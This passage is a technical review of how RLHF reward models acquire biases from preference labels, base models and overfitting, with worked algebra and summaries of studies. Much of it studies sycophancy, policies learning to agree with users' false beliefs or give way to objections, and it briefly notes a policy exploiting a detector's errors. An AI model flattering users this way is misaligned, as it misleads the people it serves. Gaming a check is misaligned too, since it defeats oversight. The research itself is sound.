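Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the rewards. In the worked example, every agreeing answer outranks every correcting one, so best-of-n returns a correction only if all n draws are corrections. Agreement rises from 30% to 1 − 0.7^n, which is 76% with four draws and 97% with ten. It would rise just as much if annotators preferred agreement only 51% of the time. In practice, rewards vary within each group and some corrections outrank some agreeing answers, so the size of the bias does matter.

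### When the effect reverses or disappears

Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with corrections and still have a lower average reward, because log-odds become very large in magnitude as a choice approaches unanimity. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers win 60% of the time against any correction, and the tenth, which is extremely fawning, wins 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall. But the tenth answer's log-odds are ln(0.01 / 0.99), or −4.6, which lowers the average to −0.09, so a very small amount of training makes agreement rarer.

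That protection doesn't last, because training soon removes the fawning answers while the other nine in ten agreeing answers keep their advantage over corrections. Once β passes about 0.1 in this example, agreement is more common than it was at the start.

If a few corrections earn very high rewards, strong optimisation can make a policy agree less, even when agreeing answers earn more on average. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, nine in ten corrections have a reward of 0, and the tenth has a reward of 2. A policy that starts at 30% agreement rises to 42% at β = 1, because most corrections score badly. At β = 5 it falls to 3%, because stronger optimisation concentrates on the highest-scoring answers, which are corrections. The direction of the effect can therefore change with the amount of training, and the average reward gap between agreeing answers and corrections reliably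 predicts it only when training is light.

If a policy never agrees with false beliefs, p is zero and optimisation leaves it at zero. Shapira and colleagues expect the effect to vanish when the policy is confident of the facts regardless of what the user believes. This expectation calls for some caution, because in the last column of the table even a policy that agrees once in a hundred times reaches 37% under strong optimisation.

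The same algebra yields a remedy. Shapira and colleagues look for the policy closest to the fully trained one, as measured by KL divergence, that agrees with false beliefs no more often than the starting policy did. They prove that there is exactly one, and that a developer would get it by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing answer, where

λ = (1/β) · ln(m₁ / m₀), or zero if that is negative.

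In the worked example, the penalty λ is 0.405 at every β, which cancels the reward gap and leaves agreement at 30%. The penalty stops training from adding sycophancy but doesn't remove existing sycophancy. It also requires a detector that can identify agreement with a false belief, and a policy trained against that detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty.

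### Measuring the tilt in real reward models

They did test how often reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions, mostly from the trivia and common-misconception benchmarks TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, and put them in prompts where the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate. They then scored all 128 with public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human preferences.

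Corrections had the higher average reward on most prompts, but the reward models failed on roughly 30 to 40% of them, where agreeing answers scored higher. This share was similar for all three models and slightly higher when the user challenged a reply.

Next they split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-n to the ordinary answers of a different policy. As n grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward was higher for agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. The same policy was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

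The best-of-n result is less surprising because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers, but it does show that a gap measured on answers written to instructions carries over to a policy's natural answers. The 30 to 40% figure is less certain. The two sets of instructions may have produced different styles as well as different positions, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have preferred an encouraging or assertive tone. They also did not control for length, and the reward models are small and old by the standards of 2026. The experiment did not measure annotators' preferences, so it tests the step from reward to policy but not the step from labels to reward.

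### Does it matter who wrote the prompt?

Annotators might favour agreement because it seems kind, even when they know the user is wrong. They might also share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, because that person holds the false belief. If so, labels from strangers would produce less sycophantic reward models. Thumbs-up clicks, like those used in the GPT-4o update, come from the person who wrote the prompt.

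The conjecture is untested, and existing datasets don't settle it. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on answers to their own prompts and tend to favour agreement with a mistaken user. PRISM's participants also wrote their own prompts but showed no such tendency. A fair test would have people who wrote the prompts and people who didn't label the same pairs of answers.

### How much of real sycophancy comes this way?

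The theory shows that biased labels can make a policy sycophantic, but not that they are the main reason chatbots are sycophantic. Several studies from 2026 suggest that other causes matter at least as much.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, three open models whose developers had released versions from each stage of training. Training on preferences raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. Before preference training, when the models had only learned to imitate example answers, their scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. This is compatible with the theory, which is about change from a starting point and predicts a fall wherever the labels favour correction. But it means the starting point mattered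 more than the amplification in these models.

Human labels may still have had an indirect influence. Larger models, which had been trained on preferences, wrote many of the example answers, and Yang and colleagues say they can't rule out that sycophancy came from those answers.

The answer also depends on what counts as sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Versions trained only to predict text already deferred to a wrong claim in the question, and did so more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable person. They mostly kept their answer when a user objected afterwards. Every version with further training gave way to objections more often than the model it came from.

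A result on OLMo 3 challenges the first step of the theory more directly. Its developers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the policy instead of training a separate reward model. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked the model 1,000 questions that it answered correctly, then had a user object in various ways. The model abandoned the right answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

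The policy became more sycophantic even though the training labels favoured correcting users over agreeing with them. A language-model judge found agreement with the user in 5.9% of the preferred answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was the preferred one 10.6% of the time.

Blank and colleagues attribute the rise to the models that wrote the answers. In about half the pairs, a large model wrote the preferred answer and a very small one wrote the rejected answer. The large model gives way to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one, and the policy seems to have learned this behavior along with the large model's other traits. When the researchers trained on these pairs with the labels swapped, the policy gave way only 0.6% of the time. Across 15 pairs of models used to write answers, the logarithm of the ratio of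 the two models' rates of giving way explained 76% of the variation in the trained policy's rate.

This result contradicts the assumption that a reward on one kind of prompt reflects labels for that kind of prompt, though the algebra linking reward to policy still holds. Of roughly 260,000 training pairs, only 11 involved a user correcting a fact, so the policy's response to objections had to generalise from pairs about other things. Checking the labels on those other pairs for sycophancy would reveal nothing wrong. A follow-up, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), also did not find the cause in OLMo 3's data, and removing 30,000 suspect pairs reduced the behaviour only slightly.

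### What happens when annotators disagree?

A P of 60% for a pair can describe very different groups of annotators. All of them might lean slightly towards the same answer, or 60% might always choose it and 40% never. The reward model is trained on the same labels in both cases.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity. It gives the example of a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions and learns from its customers' feedback. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college.

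Suppose we pool labels from students, 80% of whom are well off and find an answer without the grant information better by 1 point, while the other 20% find an answer with it better by 10 points. Averaged over all students, including the information is better by 1.2 points. But a label records which answer a student chose, not how much better they found it. The answer without the information wins 80% of comparisons, so its reward is higher by ln 4 ≈ 1.39. If the starting policy mentioned the grant half the time, the trained policy mentions it 20% of the time at β = 1 and 0.1% of the time at β = 5.

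The exception described earlier doesn't apply here, however strongly the minority feels. A strong preference in that case meant that nearly all annotators made the same choice, which 20% of annotators can't bring about on their own.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes, more realistically, that each annotator is inconsistent, especially when the two answers seem close. The labels then partly reflect how strong the preferences are. If each student in the example follows the Bradley-Terry formula, the well-off students choose the answer without the information 73% of the time, and the poorer students almost never do. That answer's share of wins falls from 80% to 58%. The majority would still win even if the grant were worth 1,000 points to the poorer students, because they already choose the other answer nearly every time and the share can't fall much further.

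Gölz and colleagues also calculate how much this can reduce users' average satisfaction. They score each user's satisfaction from 0 to 1 and assume that annotators choose an answer that is better by the full point 99.3% of the time. If each annotator labels one pair, then for any training method there is some population in which users get at most about 40% of the average satisfaction they could have had. For RLHF with a limit on how far the policy may move, the worst case gets exponentially worse as annotators become more consistent. These worst-case results don't show how large the loss usually is.

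Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a reward model trained on pooled comparisons still ranks answers by average value if annotators' deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every answer and are independent between answers. The grant example fails the same-distribution requirement because opinions about one answer vary far more than opinions about the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that when annotators always choose the answer they like better, no method can reliably recover the average from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

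With more than two answers, the result also depends on which alternatives are in the data. When the loss is at its minimum, an answer's predicted average win rate against the other candidates equals its actual one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) uses this to show that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by average win rate. This is the Borda count, a voting rule that favours broadly acceptable answers.

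*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. Across all the pairwise comparisons, red wins 7, blue 6 and green 2. Red gets the highest reward, although three of the five prefer blue to red. Without green, which nobody puts first, blue would win. Adding several near-copies of one answer to the data can change the ranking in the same way.

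Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training. In the colour example, this would put blue first. In the grant example, it would make matters worse, because it would remove the minority's labels from the data and every remaining label would favour leaving the information out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested pooling labels on HH-RLHF, where some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They trained one reward model on each set of labels and another on both. Using prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, they counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

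| Training labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model preferred the harmful answer in a quarter of cases. The two groups of annotators had answered different questions, neither making a mistake, but the training data didn't show which question each label answered. The researchers then used data with the same gap to train a model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. When they judged each answer by the bottom of its range, the model preferred the harmful answer in 13.4% of cases, while its accuracy on helpfulness fell to 66.2%.

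## Do the biases come from the annotators or from the reward model itself?

A reward model's bias could come from the labels, from the way training fits the model to them, or from the base model, the already trained language model from which the reward model is trained. Under the idealised assumptions of Shapira and colleagues' theory, any systematic tilt in a learned reward is "a statistical footprint of the feedback distribution". Real reward models, however, learn from a limited number of labels. Many reward functions fit the same labels, as Lamparth and colleagues point out, so something besides the labels has to determine which one training finds.

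### Reward models and people on the same pairs

If reward models only copied people, the two should make similar choices between answers that differ in a single trait. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested this for length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each trait, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate the trait, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites so that both versions had been through the same process. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Crowdworkers judged four of the traits, and the researchers judged vagueness themselves because those questions were about language research.

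Four public reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, chose the exaggerated version in over 60% of cases and conflicted with the human majority in 39.4%. Choosing at random would produce a conflict about half the time. Some of the conflict is ordinary disagreement over close pairs, since about 22% of individual votes also went against the majority, even after the researchers excluded ties and evenly split votes.

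Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated the correlation between each trait and a response being chosen, on a scale from −1 to +1. Averaged over the five traits, it was −0.12 for the human judges and +0.36 for a strong reward model. People slightly avoided the exaggerated traits, while the reward model clearly favoured them.

To find the source of the biases, the researchers examined 2,500 of the pairs the reward models had trained on. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was the preferred answer 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. The researchers concluded that the reward models had turned these weak cues into strong preferences. This could happen because a list is much easier to detect than a good argument.

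However, these figures can make a reward model look more extreme than it is, because they count only which answer scored higher, not by how much. Labels that favour structure 65.5% of the time support a reward difference of ln(0.655 / 0.345) ≈ 0.64. Differences in content often outweigh this, but when two answers have the same content, a reward model that had learned the labels perfectly would choose the structured one every time. The actual rate of 89.5% is therefore not evidence that the reward model exaggerated the bias in its labels, and the human judges chose the structured versions about as often.

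Jargon is also an unclear case, because the reward models were closer to their training labels than to the judges. The models chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time and the judges only 20.9%, but the labels had slightly favoured jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people notice a trait more when it is the only thing that differs, which could explain the gap between the judges and the labels. The labels may not represent ordinary annotators very well either. The Skywork-Reward project assembled them by selecting and filtering pairs from several public datasets (*Skywork-Reward*, 2024), so the imbalances partly reflect that selection.

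The length results are the best evidence that the reward models didn't simply copy the annotators' biases. Length had about the same correlation with the training labels as with the judges' choices, but the reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time and the judges only 33.7%. The labels, at least as measured here, don't explain the reward models' preference for longer versions.

### What happens when the data change

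Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the biases by fine-tuning the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the trait, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and trained on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per trait. For structure and jargon, they also mixed in ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena. The rate at which the models disagreed with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average difference between how often models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward model accuracy, hardly changed, so the models had not needed these cues to do well on it.

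Most of the improvement came from vagueness, where conflict fell by 22.7 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.0. The 3.4-point fall for length could be chance, as could the small rises for structure and sycophancy. People liked the structured answers too, so teaching the models to avoid structure could easily make agreement worse.

This experiment is limited evidence about the cause, because the new pairs always put the trait in the losing answer, which would lower its reward whether the original bias came from the labels or the base model. The experiment does show that the original data left the models' scoring of these traits easy to change, since at most 1,000 extra pairs per trait had a large effect on models that had already trained on about 80,000.

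Zhang, Xiong and colleagues did the reverse and deliberately created a bias in *From Lists to Emojis* (2024). They took pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, and removed every pair containing the format they wanted to test. They then added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had the format and the rejected answer was the same text without it. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 new pairs that differed only in format. An unbiased model should prefer the formatted answer about 50% of the time.

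| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Win rate of bold type | Win rate of lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Even 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs. Because Zhang and colleagues changed only the data, this is clear evidence that even very few labels can cause a bias. But the added pairs were unusually effective, because only format could explain their labels and no other pair in the data contradicted them. In ordinary preference data, responses with lists also differ in content from the responses they are compared with, so the same number of pairs would probably teach a reward model less about lists.

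Bold type had a 57.5% win rate in the first row, even though that model's preference data contained no bold type. With 200 test pairs, this result is only just outside the range expected from chance. If the effect is real, it may come from the base model, a version of Llama 3 that uses a lot of bold type in its own answers.

Data can probably reverse a bias as well. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five public reward models school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer and a correct one that was either about 170 words long or padded to about 480. An older model chose the correct answer much more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had selected data to discourage long-windedness, chose it less often when it was padded. The older and newer models also have different base models, so the data may not fully explain the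 reversal.

*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) provides a more controlled comparison by testing whether starting an answer with a sentence such as "I am a woman" changed its score. Before preference training, the base models had different leanings when asked directly which of two answers was better. Flan-T5-Large, for example, favoured answers beginning "I am white" over "I am hispanic", and Falcon-7B favoured the reverse. After training on pairs of Reddit comments, with upvotes as the labels, the reward models had similar preferences, consistently favouring "woman" over "man" and "black" over the other racial labels. Training on HH-RLHF produced a different pattern, in which answers without any such sentence usually did best.

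The effect could be large. A reward model based on Llama 2 and trained on legal advice from Reddit preferred an answer with "I am a woman" added to the same answer without it 98.8% of the time. Adding the sentence to the worse of two different answers reduced the model's accuracy by 18 percentage points.

These results show that the reward models' shared preference came from the data rather than the base model. They do not show that Reddit's voters favoured women, because the voters were not choosing between identical comments with and without a statement of identity. The reward models must have generalised from something else about popular comments, so a bias can come from the data even if no annotator had it.

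### What the base model contributes

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found a bias that depends much more on the base model. They had ten public reward models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma, score single words as answers to 54 prompts. Half of the prompts were versions of "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and half asked for the worst thing. The words came from a list psychologists use to study two broad kinds of value, which are agency, or individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion, or relationships ("love", "family", "friendship").

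On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words of agency higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words of communion higher. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. The averages were about four tenths of a standard deviation apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43), which is usually considered a medium effect. Even so, the ten highest-scoring words for Llama-based models included more words of communion than of agency, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33, compared with 5 and 0 for Gemma-based models.

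The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the base models gave to these words, both before and after their developers had trained them to follow instructions. Christian and colleagues also used the formula for the best possible policy in reverse. If π is the best policy that training could produce from a starting policy ρ, the reward must have been

r(x, y) = (1/β) · ln( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) + a constant for each prompt,

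where β is again the strength of optimisation. With Gemma as ρ and Llama as π, this gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. The raw ratio can be huge for words that neither model would ever say, so the researchers weighted each word's logarithm by the average of its two probabilities. For the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" came top and "Love" came second from bottom, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of different sizes.

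The ten public models may still differ in their preference data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on the same data with the same settings, and tested both every 1,000 training steps. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the difference between the two models was largest at the start and narrowed over the first four tests. It stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training, and some difference remained at the end.

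They repeated the experiment with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset. The source of the data had little effect, but the amount mattered, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to substantially weaken the difference between Llama and Gemma. A third base model, Qwen, favoured communion more strongly than Gemma did, and still differed from the others at the largest amount of data. Two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs also still differed strikingly, though their developers had used a method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, which may preserve its values too.

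Zhang and colleagues needed only a few hundred pairs to create a formatting bias because each pair was directly about formatting. General preference data probably contains few questions about whether love matters more than freedom. When the labels provide little information about a topic, the reward model keeps more of what the base model had already learned about it. If so, a small set of pairs about these values might remove the difference much faster than another 100,000 general pairs, but Christian and colleagues did not test this.

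The experiment is limited because most of its evidence comes from one-word answers, which people seldom use reward models to score. The researchers also did not ask annotators to rank the words, so we can't say whether the Llama-based or the Gemma-based models are closer to human preferences. Still, when two models are trained on the same labels, the labels can't explain why the models differ.

A reward model's base model also affects how it ranks ordinary answers. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), reward models ranked answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. They tended to rank answers from their own base model's family slightly higher than other reward models did, even after the researchers separated the reward models by training data. Training data also had an effect, as reward models trained on a dataset that included answers from Tülu models favoured Tülu answers more.

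The same project trained reward models on different combinations of base model and data, and the results show that the answer can depend on the kind of error. Five base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters all did better at spotting factual errors after training on the Tülu data (69% to 75%) than on the Skywork data (60% to 63%). On mathematics, reward models based on Qwen did best with either dataset.

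Fein and colleagues found differences in sycophancy between reward models that had been through the same training process. When the user suggested a wrong answer to questions that each model answered correctly by itself, a Qwen-based model with 8 billion parameters preferred the wrong answer 23.7% of the time, compared with 30.8% for a Llama-based model of the same size. The labels can't explain this difference, though they may still have affected sycophancy in both models.

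### How to tell the three origins apart

Researchers can test whether a bias comes from the labels by asking people like the original annotators to judge pairs of responses that differ only in the relevant trait. If these people show no preference, the reward model's bias is not simply a copy of the annotators' bias. If they do show one, researchers can remove the preference from the training data, for example by balancing the labels, and retrain the model. If the bias then disappears, it depended on the labels. Adding biased labels, as Zhang and colleagues did, shows only that labels could have caused the bias.

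The size of the reward difference is a better test for a fitting problem than which answer wins. Suppose annotators choose lists 65.5% of the time on pairs that are otherwise identical. A reward model that gives lists an average advantage of about 0.64 has reproduced their preference, while one that gives an advantage of 2 has exaggerated it, predicting that lists will win 88% of the time. Training several reward models on fresh samples of the same kind of data can also help identify overfitting. A preference that changes direction between samples is probably overfitting, though a consistent preference could still be a shortcut if the misleading feature is common throughout the data.

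One way to test whether a bias comes from the base model is to change only the starting model and keep the labels and settings fixed, as Christian and colleagues did. This can't detect a bias that all the base models share, and they may share some because their developers train them on similar text. Another test is to reverse every label and train again, as Blank and colleagues did with a policy. A preference learned from the labels should reverse, while one inherited from the base model should tend to stay the same.

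None of these studies applied all three tests to the same bias. Length would be a good bias to start with. The reward models of Bharadwaj and colleagues scored longer answers higher without clear support from their labels, and nobody has yet shown whether this came from fitting or from the base models.

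## How does a language model fine-tuned as a classifier overfit?

A reward model can overfit even when its labels are unbiased and its base model is sound. One cause is the loss, which can always fall a little further if the model becomes more certain. The other causes are what a language model learns most easily and how fine-tuning changes the knowledge it started with.

### A loss with no lowest point

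If 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, the right reward gap is 0.405, as in the earlier example. But most pairs have only one label, so the share of labels favouring A is either 100% or 0%. No finite gap corresponds to either share, so a flexible model can always lower the loss by widening the gap.

Suppose 60% of annotators would prefer A, and the one who labelled the pair did.

| Reward gap in A's favour | Loss on the label seen | Average loss on fresh labels |
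|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.405 | 0.511 | 0.673 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.927 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 1.618 |

At a gap of 4 in A's favour, the loss on the training label is almost zero, but the average loss on fresh labels is far higher than that of a model that gives A and B equal probability. The annotator had a 40% chance of choosing B instead, and a gap of 4 in B's favour has an even higher average loss of 2.42.

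In the lucky case the ranking is still right, so the model's accuracy can hold steady while its loss gets worse. Best-of-n sampling uses only the ranking, so it would give the same result on this prompt whether the gap was 0.405 or 4. In reinforcement learning, the size of the gap matters. With an optimisation strength of 1 and a starting policy that gives both answers equally often, the best possible policy gives A 60% of the time at the correct gap of 0.405 and 98% of the time at a gap of 4.

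Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) show in *Iterative Data Smoothing* how one unlucky label can lead a policy to choose a bad answer. In their example, three answers have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first with the second 1,000 times, but the first with the third only once. The third answer has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, the reward model can always lower its loss by raising the third answer's predicted reward. A policy trained hard enough on these predicted rewards will then always give the third answer, whose true reward is 0.

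They also prove that more data does not necessarily help if coverage stays uneven. For any number of comparisons n above 500, they construct a three-answer problem in which the fitted rewards have at least a 9% chance of an arbitrarily large loss on fresh labels. Each comparison has a one-in-n chance of involving the third answer. Exactly one comparison does so about 37% of the time, and the wrong answer wins that comparison 27% of the time, so both happen about 10% of the time.

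Zhu and colleagues give each answer its own score, but a neural network scores every answer with the same parameters, so it can't easily change the scores for one pair alone. This is the main reason a single pass through the data is fairly safe. During the first pass every pair is new, so a change to the network helps with later pairs only if it captures something many pairs share. On the second pass, the network can also lower the loss by recognising individual pairs. The InstructGPT researchers saw their model overfit within one pass when they shuffled their comparisons, because each answer appeared in several pairs.

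Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained reward models for three passes over the data to study memorisation. The training loss dropped sharply at the end of each pass, as expected if the models had memorised pairs from earlier passes. Accuracy on held-out labels was highest after the first pass, and by the end of the third it had fallen from 65% to 63% on one dataset and from 72% to 69% on another.

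Most practitioners therefore train for about one pass, but this is only a rule of thumb. *RewardBench 2* describes one pass as common practice, cites several recent projects that got strong results with two or more, and experiments with one, two and three.

### Shortcuts are quicker to learn

A reward model can also learn the wrong features before it sees any pair twice. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) separates shortcuts, such as length, tone or agreement with the user, from the features that reflect what people want. The loss depends only on the total gap between the rewards for the two responses, so a model can lower the loss by widening the part of the gap that comes from shortcuts. The idea comes from image classification, where a model may recognise an object by its usual background.

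Early in training, a model learns to rely on easily detected features faster than on features that are hard to detect. Suppose annotators prefer the longer answer in 65% of comparisons and the more accurate answer in 75%. Accuracy predicts the label better, but length is trivial to measure, whereas a model early in training might identify the more accurate answer only 60% of the time. If its mistakes are random, its judgement of accuracy matches the label in 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 55% of pairs. Relying on length alone can lower the average loss from 0.693 to 0.647, while relying on this judgement alone can lower it only to 0.688. At the start, the slope of the loss is also three times as steep for length as for judged accuracy, so training increases the weight on length three times as fast.

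The head start can then reinforce itself. Once the model confidently predicts that longer answers will win, the pairs in which they do win have little further effect on it, even if the annotator chose the longer answer for its accuracy. The largest losses are then on pairs where a shorter answer won. The model can reduce those losses by learning to judge content or by memorising the pairs.

A shortcut predicts the labels, so more data of the same kind won't remove it, and held-back labels from the same source won't expose it. It causes errors when the feature the model relies on no longer accompanies the preferred answer. Ye and colleagues give the example of training data in which most preferred answers agree with the user. The reward model learns to favour agreement, then misranks test pairs in which the better answer disagrees. Ye and colleagues divide features into two groups, but the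 earlier evidence on length shows that real preferences don't divide so cleanly.

### Fine-tuning can damage what the model already knew

A reward model's new output layer starts with random weights, while the layers beneath it already contain most of what the model knows about text. Fine-tuning changes all of them at once. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) argues that this can harm the pretrained layers, because they start adapting to the output layer before it has learned anything useful.

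The paper's theory concerns simple linear networks, in which a matrix B turns an input x into features and an output layer v turns the features into a prediction, vᵀBx. Training changes B only in directions that the training inputs cover, so the features of other kinds of input stay the same. The output layer then adapts to the changed features and no longer suits the unchanged ones. The paper calls this feature distortion.

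A very small example shows how this happens. Suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₂, and pretraining has already produced that sum as a feature, but x₂ is zero in every training example. If a developer freezes the feature and trains only the output layer, the output layer's weight becomes 1 and the model is correct for every input. If the developer instead trains both together in very small steps, with the output layer's weight starting at zero, the feature's weight on x₁ rises from 1 to 1.27 and the output layer's weight stops at 0.79. Their product is 1, so the model gets every training example right. But the feature's weight on x₂ is still 1, so the model gives x₂ a total weight of 0.79 instead of 1.

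On ten image benchmarks, Kumar and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with training only the output layer. Full fine-tuning was more accurate on images like those in the training data (85% against 83%) but less accurate on images of a different kind (59% against 66%). Training the output layer first and then the whole network did better than either method on both kinds of image. Stopping early did not solve the problem, because throughout full fine-tuning the network was less accurate on unfamiliar images than one with only its output layer trained. A single pass through the data limits memorisation, but may therefore do little to prevent distortion of the pretrained features.

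These results hold only when the pretrained features are good for the task and the new data are very different from the training data. If the features are weaker or the test images are close to the training images, full fine-tuning could do better on new data too.

It's unclear whether reward models meet these conditions. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory to them, noting that their output layer also starts at random. But the paper's own comparison is evidence against the image results carrying over directly. It compares a reward model trained fully on 400,000 pairs with one in which everything was frozen except a new output network. The frozen model was less accurate on held-back pairs (63.8% against 72.1%) and on two tests with different prompts and answers (66.4% against 73.4%, and 69.5%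 against 71.2%).

The most likely explanation is that features learned for predicting the next token are not good enough for judging answers, so a reward model gains more from changing them than it loses, though it may still lose something. Yang and colleagues improved accuracy on both unfamiliar tests by training the reward model to keep its ability to write text. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that ordinary training damages useful features, because the extra training task could also reduce overfitting in other ways.

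### Growing internal representations

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, looked for the place inside the network where the reward gap widens. The output layer multiplies its weights W by the hidden state h, the list of numbers with which the network represents a prompt and an answer. For a pair of answers,

reward gap = |W| · |h(preferred) − h(rejected)| · cos ψ,

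where the bars give the length of a vector and ψ is the angle between W and the difference of the two hidden states. Training can widen the gap by lengthening W, by moving the hidden states further apart, or by turning their difference towards W.

The length of W started near 1 and was still near 1 after training, in models of several sizes from two families. This is probably because the size of each update to W is proportional both to the distance between the two hidden states, which is small early in training, and to the probability the model gives to the wrong choice, which is small later. The distance between the hidden states, however, grew throughout training and became more uneven, with some pairs ending up very far apart. Hong and colleagues argue that this spread makes a reward model overconfident on its training data and unreliable on unfamiliar text.

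Their remedy adds a penalty to the loss:

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ · (average reward of all answers in the batch)².

A batch is the group of pairs the model processes in one training step, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between rewards, so the penalty fixes the overall level of the rewards, which the loss leaves undetermined.

It is less clear why penalizing the squared average reward should stop rewards from spreading out. According to the paper, the penalty pushes each answer's reward back in proportion to that reward's size. But the derivative of a squared average is the same for every answer in the batch, and a pair with rewards of +10 and −10 has no penalty because its average is zero. The measured spread of the hidden states did shrink, so the method had the intended effect, perhaps for another reason.

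To test it, Hong and colleagues trained reward models on 51,200 examples and used another reward model's scores as the true preferences. The penalised models agreed best with those scores on familiar prompts, new prompts and answers from new language models. Among the alternatives they tried, a loss designed to widen the gap further did worse than the ordinary one, which supports their explanation. Dividing out the size of the rewards also did worse, so the size must carry some useful information.

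They then trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the Skywork data and compared it with Skywork's released model on RM-Bench, a test that includes pairs with subtle differences. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Penalty strength λ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (released model) | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
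| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

The penalty made the reward model more accurate on hard pairs but less accurate on easy ones, with no overall gain. The released model did slightly worse than guessing on hard pairs, so it may have relied on a cue that helps on easy pairs and misleads on hard ones, and the penalty may have made it rely on that cue less. Hong and colleagues consider the tradeoff worthwhile because earlier work found that accuracy on hard pairs best predicts how well a policy will turn out, while accuracy on easy pairs barely predicts it.

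A small policy trained with the penalised reward model (λ = 0.001) wrote answers 39% shorter than one trained with the released model. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 judges the answers, was 9.02%, compared with 8.41% for the other policy. The paper's abstract reports this gain of 0.6 percentage points as a 7% increase, which is the relative change. Hong and colleagues did not retrain the released model, so other differences in training may also have contributed to these results.

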